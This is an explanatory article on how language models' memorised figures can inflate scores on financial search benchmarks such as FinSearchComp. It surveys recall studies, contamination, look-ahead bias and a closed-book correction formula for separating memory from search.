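# Memorised answers in financial search benchmarks, and live or time-limited tests as a remedy

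## Financial search benchmarks and the worry about memorised answers

A financial search benchmark is a set of questions that tests whether an AI system can find financial data, such as a share price or a line in a company's accounts. Its builders compare each system's answers with an answer key and report the percentage it gets right. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about Starbucks's total assets on September 27, 2020, which has a fixed answer, and a similar-looking question about IBM's latest closing price, whose answer can change every trading day.

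The Starbucks question is a fixed question because later events cannot change its answer. Starbucks (2020) reported total assets of $29,374.5 million for that date in its year-end results. The IBM question is a live question: its answer changes with each trading day, so the grader has to fetch the correct figure from a data source at the time of grading. IBM closed at $329.24 on June 2, 2026, based on the price and the day's change in FinancialContent's *International Business Machines (NYSE:IBM) Stock Quote* (2026). It closed at $232.76 on September 23, according to Lincoln (2026), in *International Business Machines (NYSE:IBM) Stock Price Down 2.4%*. By early November the shares were trading at about $246, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *IBM Drops Nearly 4% in a Single Session to $246* (2026).

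A language model could answer the Starbucks question from memory, but without searching it could only guess the answer to the IBM question, because the right number did not exist when the model was trained.

### How a figure gets into a model, and when that stops

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In the main phase of training, called pretraining, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. If many documents put the same digits after the words "Starbucks" and "total assets", these adjustments accumulate, and the model may later produce those digits when a user asks for the figure. Producing a fact from the parameters this way is called recall, or memorisation.

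Much of the training text comes from the web. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) lists publicly available internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic also removes duplicates, but removing repeated documents may not remove a number that appears in many different ones, such as the Starbucks total. That total appears in the company's own release, and Stock Analysis on Net reprints it in a table built from the annual reports.

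That table also shows how recall can go wrong. Starbucks had total assets of $29,445.5 million at the end of fiscal 2023, within 0.3% of the 2020 figure. A model that has memorised only "about $29.4 billion" does not know either number precisely enough, since the answer key for the 2020 question allows only for rounding.

A released model's parameters stay fixed after training ends. Its stated cutoff is the date when, according to the developer, its training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026 as that model's cutoff. Anthropic warns users in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that a model may lack information about anything that happened after its cutoff.

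A single cutoff date overstates how sharply a model's knowledge ends. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, but describes the model's knowledge as "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for months or years, so the training data contains less about events shortly before the cutoff. In Anthropic's later *Models overview*, the two dates are the same for one model and five months apart for two others. The cutoff alone therefore does not settle whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recall a figure published in spring 2025.

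A search agent is a language model that can call tools before it answers. In *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues (2025) gave their models a Google search and a search of EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database of company filings. Two more tools stored the text of web pages and retrieved passages from it. The model writes a request, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model either makes another request or answers. The agent has to go through this loop to find IBM's latest price. For the Starbucks total, it can either search or give a number it has memorised. A model's closed-book score is the share of questions it still answers correctly when the tester removes all the tools.

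### Benchmarks that supply the document, and benchmarks that make the agent find it

Early financial question sets did not test search. In *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the difficulty lay in calculation. Eleven finance professionals wrote 8,281 questions about pages from large US companies' earnings reports from 1999 to 2019, and the system under test received the relevant page with each question. *FinQA* expresses the task in terms of P(A | T, E, Q), the probability of an answer A given a table T, the surrounding text E and the question Q.

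One example uses a page from the annual report of Garmin, which makes navigation devices, and asks how the number of shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006. The text gives the total fair value of the shares that vested in each year, and the table gives an average fair value per option. The system has to divide the total by the average for each year and then subtract one result from the other. It is given both the text and the table, but must work out which numbers to use and the order of the steps.

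Many of these questions are unclear without the page they were written about. "What was the net change in tax positions in 2014?" names no company, so even a model that had memorised every tax note filed that year could not identify the right one. A model could still have memorised the question itself and its answer, because Chen and colleagues published the whole dataset.

Later benchmarks tied questions less closely to a single page. A survey table in *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) lists DocFinQA, a 2024 set that pairs FinQA's questions with complete company reports averaging about 123,000 words. It also lists T²-RAGBench, which rewrites questions from FinQA and two related sets so that they stand on their own and can test retrieval. But a question detailed enough for a search system to find the right report is also detailed enough for a model to recall the figure.

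In a true search benchmark, the agent receives only the question and some tools. When Hu and colleagues compared eight earlier financial benchmarks with their own, only one of the eight, the Finance Agent Benchmark, required a search of open sources. More have followed, including *FinFIRST* (2026), which sets 123 expert-written tasks and grades both the answer and the evidence behind it. Of the attempts that reached a correct answer, 17.48% lacked a complete chain of evidence that a reader could verify. In those attempts, the agent may have recalled the answer, or it may have searched properly and documented the search badly.

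*FrontierFinance* (2026) moves further from the single-number format, with 220 research requests and 11,543 grading criteria. The paper's stated reason is that recent models now score close to the maximum on the narrower tasks. A long research report is harder to recite from memory than one number, but individual criteria can still depend on facts that a model memorised.

Memorised answers distort a score most when the benchmark tests whether a system can find a figure. A system that is given the page gains little from remembering its contents, and it still has to do the calculation. A search agent that remembers Starbucks' total assets can answer without searching, yet it gets the same mark as an agent that located the filing, picked the right year and read the right line.

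Memorised answers can make a benchmark score misleading to a firm that is deciding whether to buy an agent. The firm wants to know how the agent will handle next quarter's accounts, which it can't recall because they haven't been published yet. Recalled figures also come without a source, which makes them harder to check, and in finance somebody has to check them. Someone who only wants the number might not mind.

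The number of search steps a question seems to need is a poor guide to whether a model can answer it from memory. Hu and colleagues ask in which month between January 2010 and April 2025 the S&P 500 share index rose the most. Working that out from prices means comparing 184 months, but the answer, April 2020 with a rise of 12.68%, may appear as a single fact in the model's training data.

### Recall, contamination and look-ahead bias

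Discussions of memorised answers often run together problems that have different causes and call for different cures.

A model can recall a public fact without having seen the benchmark. Starbucks published its total assets in October 2020, years before FinSearchComp existed. A model trained on that release, or on any page that repeats it, may produce the figure no matter who asks or how they word the question.

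Contamination is the presence of the benchmark's own questions or answers in the training data. The project page for *FinSearchComp Benchmark* shows the Starbucks question with "$29374.5 million" beneath it, and Hu and colleagues also released the dataset on GitHub and Hugging Face. A developer whose web crawl includes one of those pages may end up training a model on the test itself. In principle, contamination leaves different traces from learning the company's accounts. A model that has learned only the printed question and answer has no particular reason to get the previous year's total, $19,219.6 million, whereas one that has learned Starbucks' accounts might well give both. The project page does not leak an answer to the IBM question, because it gives that answer as "Will change".

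Bigeard and colleagues keep 337 of their 537 questions private to limit contamination, which keeps that part of the answer key off the web. This doesn't prevent recall, because the answers come from public filings that a model may have read.

Look-ahead bias arises when a test is set in the past and the system uses information that became available only later. Suppose a test places an agent on October 15, 2020 and asks it to estimate Starbucks' total assets at the fiscal year end of September 27. An analyst on that day had no year-end balance sheet, because Starbucks did not publish it until October 29, 32 days after the date it describes. A model trained in 2025 may recall the figure of $29,374.5 million, or an agent could find the release with an ordinary web search, and either result would look like remarkable forecasting. This is a different problem from recall in a plain look-up test,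 where the model gets a correct answer by the wrong method, because here nobody could have had the answer on the test date.

The example also shows why a financial figure needs both the date it describes and the date it became public. The publication date determines whether using the figure introduces look-ahead bias.

### The objection to purely historical questions

The best-known version of the objection comes from Hu and colleagues, who presented FinSearchComp at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of them work at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, and one is at Columbia Business School. They grant that the Finance Agent Benchmark tests an agent from question to final answer, but object that its "use of only historical data permits success via memorization". They later describe its data as static and conclude that the benchmark does not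 evaluate search adequately.

A historical figure does not change, so a model may have seen it in training and be able to recall it without searching. A correct answer therefore does not establish that the agent can search. This is hard to dispute, because it requires only that recall be possible. The conclusion that the benchmark fails also requires that models actually recall such figures, accurately enough to pass and often enough to affect the score. Hu and colleagues offer some evidence from their own benchmark, where models without search scored low but mostly above zero on historical questions. They attribute this to "parametric memory", and add that what the models recalled was approximate and often out of date.

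To guard against memorised answers, Bigeard and colleagues had their experts concentrate on documents published in 2024 or later, "after most training cutoffs". This gave only partial protection for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the stronger models they tested, because Anthropic dates its training data to November 2024. It gives none for GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff of April 2026 is later than the benchmark's publication in August 2025, and so later than every document its questions could draw on.

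The same objection applies to most of FinSearchComp itself, since 391 of its 635 questions are historical and have fixed answers. Dropping such questions would leave out a routine part of analysts' work. Hu and colleagues estimate that an analyst looks up old figures 10 to 30 times a day, taking five to ten minutes each time.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. One is to ask live questions, such as the one about IBM, and grade them against current market data. Another is to write recent-fact questions, which have stable answers but depend on something published shortly before the benchmark was built. *An Agent Framework for Real-Time Financial Information Searching with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early set of 1,500 such questions, covering June to October 2024. Testers can also draw all their questions from a held-out period, which begins after the model's knowledge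 ends. Tests set in the past can use time-limited retrieval, which restricts the search tool to documents that existed on a chosen date.

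## Which financial figures models recall, and how accurately

Researchers test a model's recall of old figures by asking it for the value of a named data series on a given date, without search or other tools. They compare its answers with the published values to measure how many figures it can reproduce and how exactly.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested the recall of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model whose training data ends in October 2023. Their basic question asks for the closing value of a stock index on a given day, with no other context. The model must give a precise number and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The dates run from January 1990 to February 2025. Those from October 2023 onward act as a control, because the model can only guess at them. For these later dates, the researchers told GPT-4o that its training data ran to the end of 2025, probably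 to stop it from declining to answer. It still declined to give an S&P 500 level for 62 of 354 days.

### GPT-4o before and after its cutoff

Each error below is the average gap between the model's answers and the true values, counting answers that were too high and too low alike. Errors are in percentage points for economic rates and as a percentage of the true value for prices and index levels.

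| Figure requested from GPT-4o | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, monthly | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US inflation, monthly | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| US GDP growth, quarterly | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |
| Meta share price, end of month | 0.37% | 29.60% |
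| Apple share price, end of month | 36.44% | 15.46% |

GPT-4o's figures for the S&P 500 were off by an average of 0.61% over 8,488 trading days, or about 24 points when the index stands at 4,000. Nobody could be that accurate by guessing. After the cutoff, the index rose and nearly all the model's errors were underestimates.

Unemployment usually changes slowly, a property called persistence, so a model that repeats the last rate it knows will stay fairly close for a while. This may explain why the error after the cutoff is only 0.26 points. The error of 0.03 points over the 405 months before the cutoff, which include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, is stronger evidence of recall.

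GPT-4o recalled recent figures much more accurately than old ones. In runs that split the S&P 500 data by period, its average error was 1.39% for the 1990s, 0.67% for 2000 to 2008, 0.05% for 2009 to 2015, and 0.03% from 2016 up to the cutoff. These runs also included an instruction to ignore information after a certain date, but the model evidently still recalled the later values. The monthly change in US payrolls shows the same pattern. GPT-4o's average error was 66.30% over the whole period before the cutoff, but rounded to zero over the last nine years of that period. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that the training data contains more text about recent figures.

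Accuracy also varied with company size. The researchers sorted US companies into five groups by market value and drew 50 from each group every year. For prices from 2014 to the cutoff, GPT-4o's average error was 3.16% for the largest companies and 15.24% for the smallest. Part of that gap may not be due to memory, because small companies' share prices tend to swing more, so a vague idea of the price produces a larger error. Over the full period since 1990, the model also declined to answer more often for the smallest companies (6,828 times) than for the largest (3,576 times).

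Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, shows the same pattern as GPT-4o. Its figures for the three main US indices were off by an average of 2% to 4.5% for dates before its cutoff and 14% to 18% for later dates.

### Why Apple's price looks harder to recall than Meta's

GPT-4o's average error on Apple's share price before the cutoff was about a hundred times its error on Meta's, even though Apple is a well-known company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point to Apple's longer price history. Its series starts in 1990, while Meta's starts in May 2012, when the company listed its shares, so the Apple test includes many more old prices.

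Stock splits may explain part of the gap. In a split, a company replaces each share with several cheaper ones, and many data services then divide the older prices to keep the series comparable. Apple split its shares seven-for-one in 2014 and four-for-one in 2020, so a share that traded at $560 before those two splits appears in an adjusted price table at $20. The test question gave only a ticker symbol and a date, without specifying an adjusted or original price. If the reference data held the original price, a model that had memorised the adjusted one perfectly would give an answer 96% too low.

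Several of the results fit this explanation. The answers for Apple were 35% too low on average, and the average absolute error was only slightly larger, so nearly all the big misses were underestimates. Ordinary forgetting should produce more overestimates. The answers for Meta, which had never split its shares, show almost no bias in either direction. GPT-4o was also more accurate on Apple after its cutoff than before it, which is odd if memory is the only problem, although this result rests on only 11 answers. Nvidia split its shares ten-for-one in June 2024, too late for GPT-4o to know about it, and the model's eight answers for Nvidia after the cutoff were on average 436% too high.

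This is only a partial explanation. Adjusting old prices for dividends also lowers them, and when an adjusted price is below a dollar, a few cents of rounding become a large percentage error. Repeating the test with a question that specifies "as traded" or "adjusted for splits" would show how much of Apple's 36% comes from forgetting. Benchmark questions about old share prices also need to specify one or the other, or the benchmark will mark some correct answers wrong.

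### Earlier prices as a cue, and why a miss proves little

In a second version of the test, the researchers gave GPT-4o the two previous prices before asking for the next one. Its average error for dates before the cutoff fell from 36.44% to 5.89% for Apple and from 26.62% to 4.57% for Microsoft.

Such a cue should help recall, because two dated prices make the prompt look more like the price tables in the model's training data. They also indicate whether the answer should be an adjusted or unadjusted price. But the cue makes guessing easier too, because most prices do not move far in a day or a month. With two earlier closes in the prompt, GPT-4o's error on the S&P 500 was only slightly lower before the cutoff (0.50%) than after it (0.64%). Only the direction of the daily move still separates recall from guessing. The model got it right on 80.8% of days before the cutoff and 54.4% after.

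For the wider sample of companies, even a correct answer about the direction of the price is poor evidence of memorisation. When given the earlier prices, GPT-4o got the direction right in 74% to 76% of cases before the cutoff, depending on company size. It did about as well after the cutoff, at 72% to 76%, when it could not have memorised anything, so most of its correct answers did not come from memory of the price.

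Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that recall tests give only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. A model that keeps producing exact closing values for arbitrary dates must have stored them, but if it fails, either the figure is missing or the prompt did not bring it out. Wording alone can change the result. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to "forecast" the S&P 500's close on past dates, its average error for dates before its training cutoff rose from 0.61% to 2.76%.

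A search agent sees company names, dates and neighbouring figures in its search results, and any of these could prompt it to recall a figure that the question alone would not. A model with a low closed-book score could therefore still draw more on memory when it can search.

### Newer models and the market excess return

*NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) tested several models newer than GPT-4o, from 2025 and 2026, mainly on the market excess return. This is the amount by which US stocks beat Treasury bills in a given month, as recorded in a data library maintained by the finance professor Kenneth French. The four main models each received 120 questions about months between July 1963 and December 2022 and had no tools.

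Kotawala counts how often an answer falls within 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) of the published return. This is a fairly strict test, because the monthly returns typically vary by about 4.5 points. The correlation is a looser measure of whether the answers rise and fall with the true values, and would be 1 if they did so perfectly. The last column below comes from a separate run of 40 months.

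| Model | Market excess return: within 0.25 points | Market excess return: correlation with true values | S&P 500 monthly return: within 0.25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60% | 0.99 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 0.94 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 0.97 | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 0.57 | 38% |

Sonnet 4.6's results show why the two measures need separate columns. Its answers had a 0.97 correlation with the market's ups and downs, yet about two thirds were off by more than a quarter of a point. That correlation would impress a researcher testing whether a model "remembers" the 2008 crash, but most of the answers would fail a benchmark that requires precise numbers.

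The gap between the two series is good evidence that models recall prominent figures better. The S&P 500's monthly return and the market excess return have a correlation of 0.99, so neither is inherently harder to learn. But newspapers and websites print the S&P 500 constantly, while the excess return mainly interests finance researchers. All 40 of Opus 4.7's S&P 500 answers were within a quarter of a percentage point of the correct figure.

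French's library also contains less familiar series, such as the difference in returns between small and large companies. On five of these, no model got more than 15% of its answers within a quarter of a point in the main comparison. Opus 4.7 recalled few of the small-minus-large numbers but had the rough shape of the series, as its answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the true values when Kotawala pooled three samples. Recall was also weak for old data. For months between 1926 and 1965, the correlation for the market excess return was only 0.50 for Opus 4.7 and 0.31 for Sonnet 4.6.

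Kotawala also asked Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 about the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026, which lie near the likely end of their training data. Opus answered for eight months and Sonnet for three. For the rest, they mostly declined, citing the limits of their knowledge. Their answers had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 respectively with the true values. A model that was only producing plausible returns would have answered for all 14 months and got many of them badly wrong, so the result supports recall. However, it rests on only 11 answers. Kotawala does not claim a specific cutoff for either model, and some or all of the months they answered may have been in the training data.

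### How often a model has to see a number

None of these tests shows how often a figure appeared in training, because the companies don't publish their training data. Kotawala therefore ran a small experiment in which the number of appearances was known. The experiment used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, an open model small enough to retrain with little compute, and an invented monthly series of 480 random values. Because the values were new and random, the model could not have been trained on them before and could not infer them.

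The extra training text mentioned each date and its value 0, 1, 5 or 20 times, with filler to keep the total length the same. Training passed through the text eight times, so 20 mentions meant 160 exposures. Kotawala then tested five candidate values for each of 30 months and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. Random choice would pick the true value 20% of the time. The model ranked the true value first in 10% of months after no mentions, 13% after one, 67% after five and 93% after 20. The 67% figure is an average over four training runs that differed a good deal.

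At 20 mentions, the model could also write out all 30 values exactly when asked an ordinary question. At five mentions, the two tests gave very different results. The best of the four runs ranked the true value first for 29 of the 30 months, but gave it in an ordinary answer for only five months. This is an example of the lower bound that Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe, because the model had stored something about nearly every value, but ordinary questions did not reveal most of it.

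When the true value did not rank first, the top-ranked value was usually the one for an adjacent month. This happened in all six such errors in one run and in 11 of 15 in another. The model had learned the numbers but not reliably which dates they belonged to. In a benchmark built on company accounts, the equivalent mistake would be to give last year's revenue for this year's. An answer key that allows only for rounding would normally catch this, but a looser one might not.

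The experiment shows that repeated exposure is enough to produce this kind of recall, but it doesn't establish how many mentions a large commercial model needs, since those models are far bigger and learn each number among trillions of other words.

### Revenue and earnings from company filings

Index levels and unemployment rates are among the most widely published numbers. Benchmark questions are more often about a line in one company's accounts, which might appear far less frequently in a model's training data.

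*Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (Ye, 2026) provides the closest match to the questions in financial search benchmarks. It tested whether models could recall 126 annual revenue figures without tools. The figures came from US Securities and Exchange Commission filings by 19 US companies for fiscal years 2018 to 2024. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reported figure. Qwen3.8-27b, a mid-sized open model, was correct in 49.2% of 252 attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in about 84% of 630. These rates are high for ordinary line items, but they come from only 19 companies, and the 5% margin lets in some wrong answers. For example, if a company's revenue grew by 3%, the previous year's figure would pass.

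In a much larger test, which covers companies that hardly anyone writes about, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models for the revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies between 1980 and 2022. The test, described in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, had about 197,000 questions and accepted any answer within 10% of the true figure. Llama-3-70B got only 54% of companies right for 2017 and 6% for 1995. The four models tested on the full set generally did better on recent years, but all of them were less accurate for 2021 and 2022. The paper doesn't explain this drop, which may be another case of training data containing less about the period shortly before a cutoff.

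Size again had a strong effect. For Llama-3-70B, a tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. If the model had a 50% chance of giving one company's revenue correctly, it would have about a 73% chance for a company with ten times the market value. Recall was also better for companies with more individual shareholders and more frequently viewed filings. These characteristics are correlated, and the study examined them one at a time, so its results don't show which matters most. They probably all reflect how much text about a company exists.

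Ye used newer models and a stricter margin, but tested a handful of companies instead of nearly every listed one, so the difference between 54% and 84% should not be read as two years of progress. Benchmark writers tend to choose well-known companies, such as Starbucks or IBM, so recall on their questions is likely to be near the top of these ranges.

Models' recall of earnings per share, the profit that belongs to each share, is also limited in time. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of dated multiple-choice questions to measure the month at which each model's financial knowledge runs out. For two models, Sol and Luna, recall of quarterly earnings per share fell significantly after that month.

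The margin for error decides how much of this recall would earn a mark. Starbucks' total assets of $29,374.5 million in 2020 give a sense of the scale:

| Margin around the Starbucks figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| 0.61%, GPT-4o's average error on the S&P 500 | $179 million |
| 5%, the margin that Ye used | $1,469 million |
| 10%, the margin that Shah and colleagues used | $2,937 million |

Even the smallest of these margins is far wider than rounding would require. All three would also accept Starbucks' nearly identical total for 2023. The high recall rates for revenue therefore cannot be applied to a benchmark that requires the exact figure. None of these revenue tests reports how often a model reproduces a filing's figure to the last digit. Models without search scored low on FinSearchComp's historical questions, which suggests that exact recall is much less common than recall within 5%.

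### Figures that models misremember

Memory can also lower a score, because a model that recalls a wrong figure with high confidence may skip the search that would have found the right one.

Shah and colleagues counted wrong numbers separately from replies that gave no number, and found more wrong numbers for large companies. A tenfold increase in market value raised the odds of a wrong figure from Llama-3-70B by about a fifth. Models apparently give a figure, rather than none, more often for companies they recall better, which produces more correct figures and more wrong ones. This would explain why they give more wrong figures for large companies even though they recall those companies better.

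Some models give figures for things that do not exist. Kotawala asked eight models for monthly returns on five invented series and funds, including a "Gleason-Zeta volatility-conditioned residual factor". The three Claude models declined all 180 times. The other five, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, gave a number in 295 of 300 cases. A plausible figure, confidently stated, is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised anything, and recall tests have to score accuracy instead of counting answers.

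A model's stated confidence is a weak guide to its accuracy. For the S&P 500 before the cutoff, the correlation between GPT-4o's confidence rating and the size of its error was only −0.14. It would be close to −1 if higher confidence reliably meant a smaller error.

Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, studied false recall more directly, though with news events instead of company figures. They asked four models (Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to recall the outcomes of 1,300 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and to give supporting details. One model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but dated the ceremony a week late. In finance, where the date is often part of the question, that kind of error would lead to the wrong figure.

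The researchers then had the models forecast other events, and compared each forecast with the model's memory of the ten most similar past questions. Forecasts were worst where the model had misremembered those past outcomes. Having no memory of them was also associated with worse forecasts, but the estimated effect was about a third as large. Bhaskara and colleagues conclude that reducing false memories should take priority over adding knowledge. They acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Limited training data on a subject could produce both the false memories and the poor forecasts. They also didn't test whether a false memory persists once a model can search.

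### Why tests for training data do not settle the matter

Membership inference is meant to test directly whether a given text was in a model's training data, without asking the model questions. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of the text, on the theory that these are higher for text the model was trained on. If a score based on these probabilities is above some threshold, that counts as a sign that the text was in the training set.

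In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods on 42,800 financial prompts about 50 large US companies, covering dates from 2019 to mid-2024. They used seven open models with different training cutoffs and checked, for each date, whether the scores could pick out the models whose training data extended that far. They measured success as the probability that a model whose training period includes the date gets a higher score than one whose training period does not, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

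Using raw scores, the method's success reached as high as 0.99. But models differ in how they score text of any kind, and those differences had little to do with the dates. If a model gives high scores to nearly everything and also has a late cutoff, the method will seem to detect training data when it has only identified the model. When Roy and colleagues compared each score only with others from the same model, success fell to between 0.487 and 0.537. They had reported in the paper's first version that filtering out suspect predictions this way improved trading results, but withdrew that conclusion in the second version after an audit found errors in the original analysis.

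The poor results agree with earlier work that Roy and colleagues cite. Duan and colleagues found that membership inference does little better than chance on pretraining data. Das and colleagues found that methods which don't use the model could beat the leading tests on nine published datasets by exploiting differences, such as dates, between texts labelled as training data and texts labelled as unseen.

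The near-chance result is not conclusive. All seven models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models may memorise more. The study also labelled data as part of a model's training set if it was dated before the model's cutoff, but a cutoff does not guarantee that any particular price or report was included. Some of the apparent failures could therefore be labelling errors.

For a benchmark of financial figures, asking the model for the number is more useful than a membership test, which checks whether a particular text was in the model's training data. Even an accurate membership test could show only that the model had trained on one copy of Starbucks' results, not whether it remembers the figure. The model might have retained nothing from that copy, or might have learned the figure from another page. Membership tests also need word-by-word probabilities, which many commercial services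 do not provide.

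## Why a correct answer does not show that the model searched

The objection to purely historical questions has four steps:

1. The grader looks only at the final answer.
2. The answer became public before the model's training data ended, and it has not changed since.
3. A model can memorise such a figure and reproduce it accurately enough to pass.
4. A correct answer may therefore have come from memory, and the mark does not show whether it did.

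The claim about the grader is true of FinSearchComp (Hu et al.), in which a language model compares each final answer with the answer key and awards either 1 or 0. Whether an answer was public early enough for the model to memorise it depends on the model's cutoff. The claim about accuracy is the most open to dispute, because exact recall seems to be much less common than approximate recall.

Even if every step of this argument is correct, it shows only that a single correct answer could have come from either memory or search. A benchmark score covers hundreds of answers, so the size of the problem depends on the model's closed-book score, which is the share of questions it answers correctly without searching. If a model scores 70% with search and 2% closed-book, almost all of its correct answers came from search, but with a closed-book score of 45%, more than half of them could have come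 from memory.

Even a search in the agent's tool-call log does not prove that the agent found the answer by searching. An agent may remember Starbucks' total assets and run one search to confirm the number before answering.

### A formula for separating memory from search

Let S be an agent's score with tools and k its closed-book score. Let f be the share of the remaining questions, which it cannot answer closed-book, that it solves by searching. Then:

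S = k + (1 − k)f

For example, an agent that answers 40 of 100 questions from memory and finds the answers to half of the other 60 scores 70%. A tester can work out f, the share of non-memorised answers that the agent finds, by running the benchmark once with tools (score S) and once without (score k), then calculating f = (S − k) / (1 − k). This assumes that an agent with tools still gives every correct answer it would have given without them.

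*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports both scores for several models on BrowseComp, a general benchmark of 1,266 questions that require sustained web browsing. In the results below, a model gets credit for a question if at least one of its four attempts is correct.

| | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book score (k) | 44.5% | 20.4% |
| Gain from tools | 28.5 points | 49.4 points |
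| Score with tools (S) | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Share of remaining questions solved (f) | 51% | 62% |

MiniMax has the higher total, but DeepSeek found a larger share of the answers it did not already know. Someone who saw only the totals would choose MiniMax as the better searcher.

Some details of the test weaken this example. DeepSeek took the closed-book test with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have lowered k and therefore raised f. For its f to fall to MiniMax's level, though, its closed-book score would have to be about 38% instead of 20.4%. The order of the totals also depends on the scoring rule, since DeepSeek led by 61.4% to 60.4% when the researchers averaged the four attempts. DeepSeek's higher f still fits its higher score on LiveBrowseComp's own questions, which depend on very recent facts (38.3% against 28.0%).

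Closed-book scores in these tests ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, with an average of 38.9%. Some of the four benchmarks test expert knowledge more than browsing. The prompt also included an instruction to make a best guess when uncertain, so some correct answers may have come from deduction or luck instead of a memorised fact.

A high total score limits how much memorised answers can distort the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a BrowseComp score of 91.2% for Kimi K3, a newer model, but gives no closed-book score. Even if Kimi K3 had memorised as many answers as MiniMax, its f would be 84%. It would need to have memorised about 82% of the answers for its f to fall to MiniMax's 51%.

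### Search with the supporting documents removed

*LiveBrowseComp* also tested agents whose search tool worked normally but could not find the evidence they needed. It used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with its own library of documents. The library's creators had labelled which documents support each answer, which are irrelevant, and which look relevant but do not help. The researchers removed all the supporting documents and had the agents search the rest.

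| Model | Closed-book score | Score with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this search tool than with no tools. On average, the agents kept at most a quarter of the answers they could give closed-book.

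*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their existing guesses, and struggle when they find no confirmation. But the agents may instead have followed misleading documents over correct answers they had memorised. That would also be a fault, though nearly the opposite of relying too much on memory.

The instructions may also explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt called for a best guess, while the default search prompt called for cross-checking sources and avoiding unsupported speculation. An agent that followed the search prompt might abandon a remembered answer it could not confirm, which is often the right thing to do in finance. Repeating the test with the same instructions in both conditions would show how much of the drop comes from the search results.

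### Where the search queries come from

The researchers then traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. They counted the query as coming from the model if that was the model's own reasoning, and from retrieval if it was a search result. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries came from the model, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

The agents also made little use of good evidence when they found it. The researchers checked whether a supporting document influenced the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. Among the four models with published rates, this happened from 24.7% of the time for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

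These results show that the agents mostly follow their own ideas, but an idea that starts in the model's reasoning is not necessarily a memorised answer. A human researcher also guesses at a likely company or document and then checks it. The rise in later rounds may be partly because agents whose searches are going well tend to finish early, so their questions drop out of those rounds.

The query results suggest that memory affects f as well as k. A model that does not know a company's revenue may still remember which report contains it, or which of two similarly named companies the question means. Memory then helps the model considerably in its search. The formula attributes this help to search, along with any figure that the search results prompt the model to recall.

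### Why subtracting the closed-book score is only a partial repair

Subtracting k from S is the obvious way to remove the effect of memory. The test with supporting documents removed shows why this can go wrong: an agent with tools may lose answers that it would otherwise have given. If r is the share of those answers that it keeps, the formula becomes:

S = rk + (1 − k)f

The simple version sets r at 100%. If r is lower, search must have contributed more to reach the same total. The table below applies several values of r to the two BrowseComp results.

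| Share of known answers kept (r) | f for MiniMax M2.5 | f for DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 62% |
| 90% | 59% | 65% |
| 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 70% | 75% | 70% |

DeepSeek's advantage disappears if both agents lose a fifth of the answers they knew, and MiniMax moves ahead if they lose more. The low scores in the test with supporting documents removed do not give the right value of r for ordinary search, because an agent searching normally can usually find a page that confirms a correct memory. For MiniMax, r must have been at least 39% in the ordinary test, because with a lower value it would have had to solve more than 100% of the remaining questions.

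A tester can measure r by comparing the two runs question by question. r is the share of the questions the model got right closed-book that it also got right with tools. This comparison takes no extra work once both runs exist, but it requires the result for each question as well as the totals. The tester should also repeat each run, since a model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

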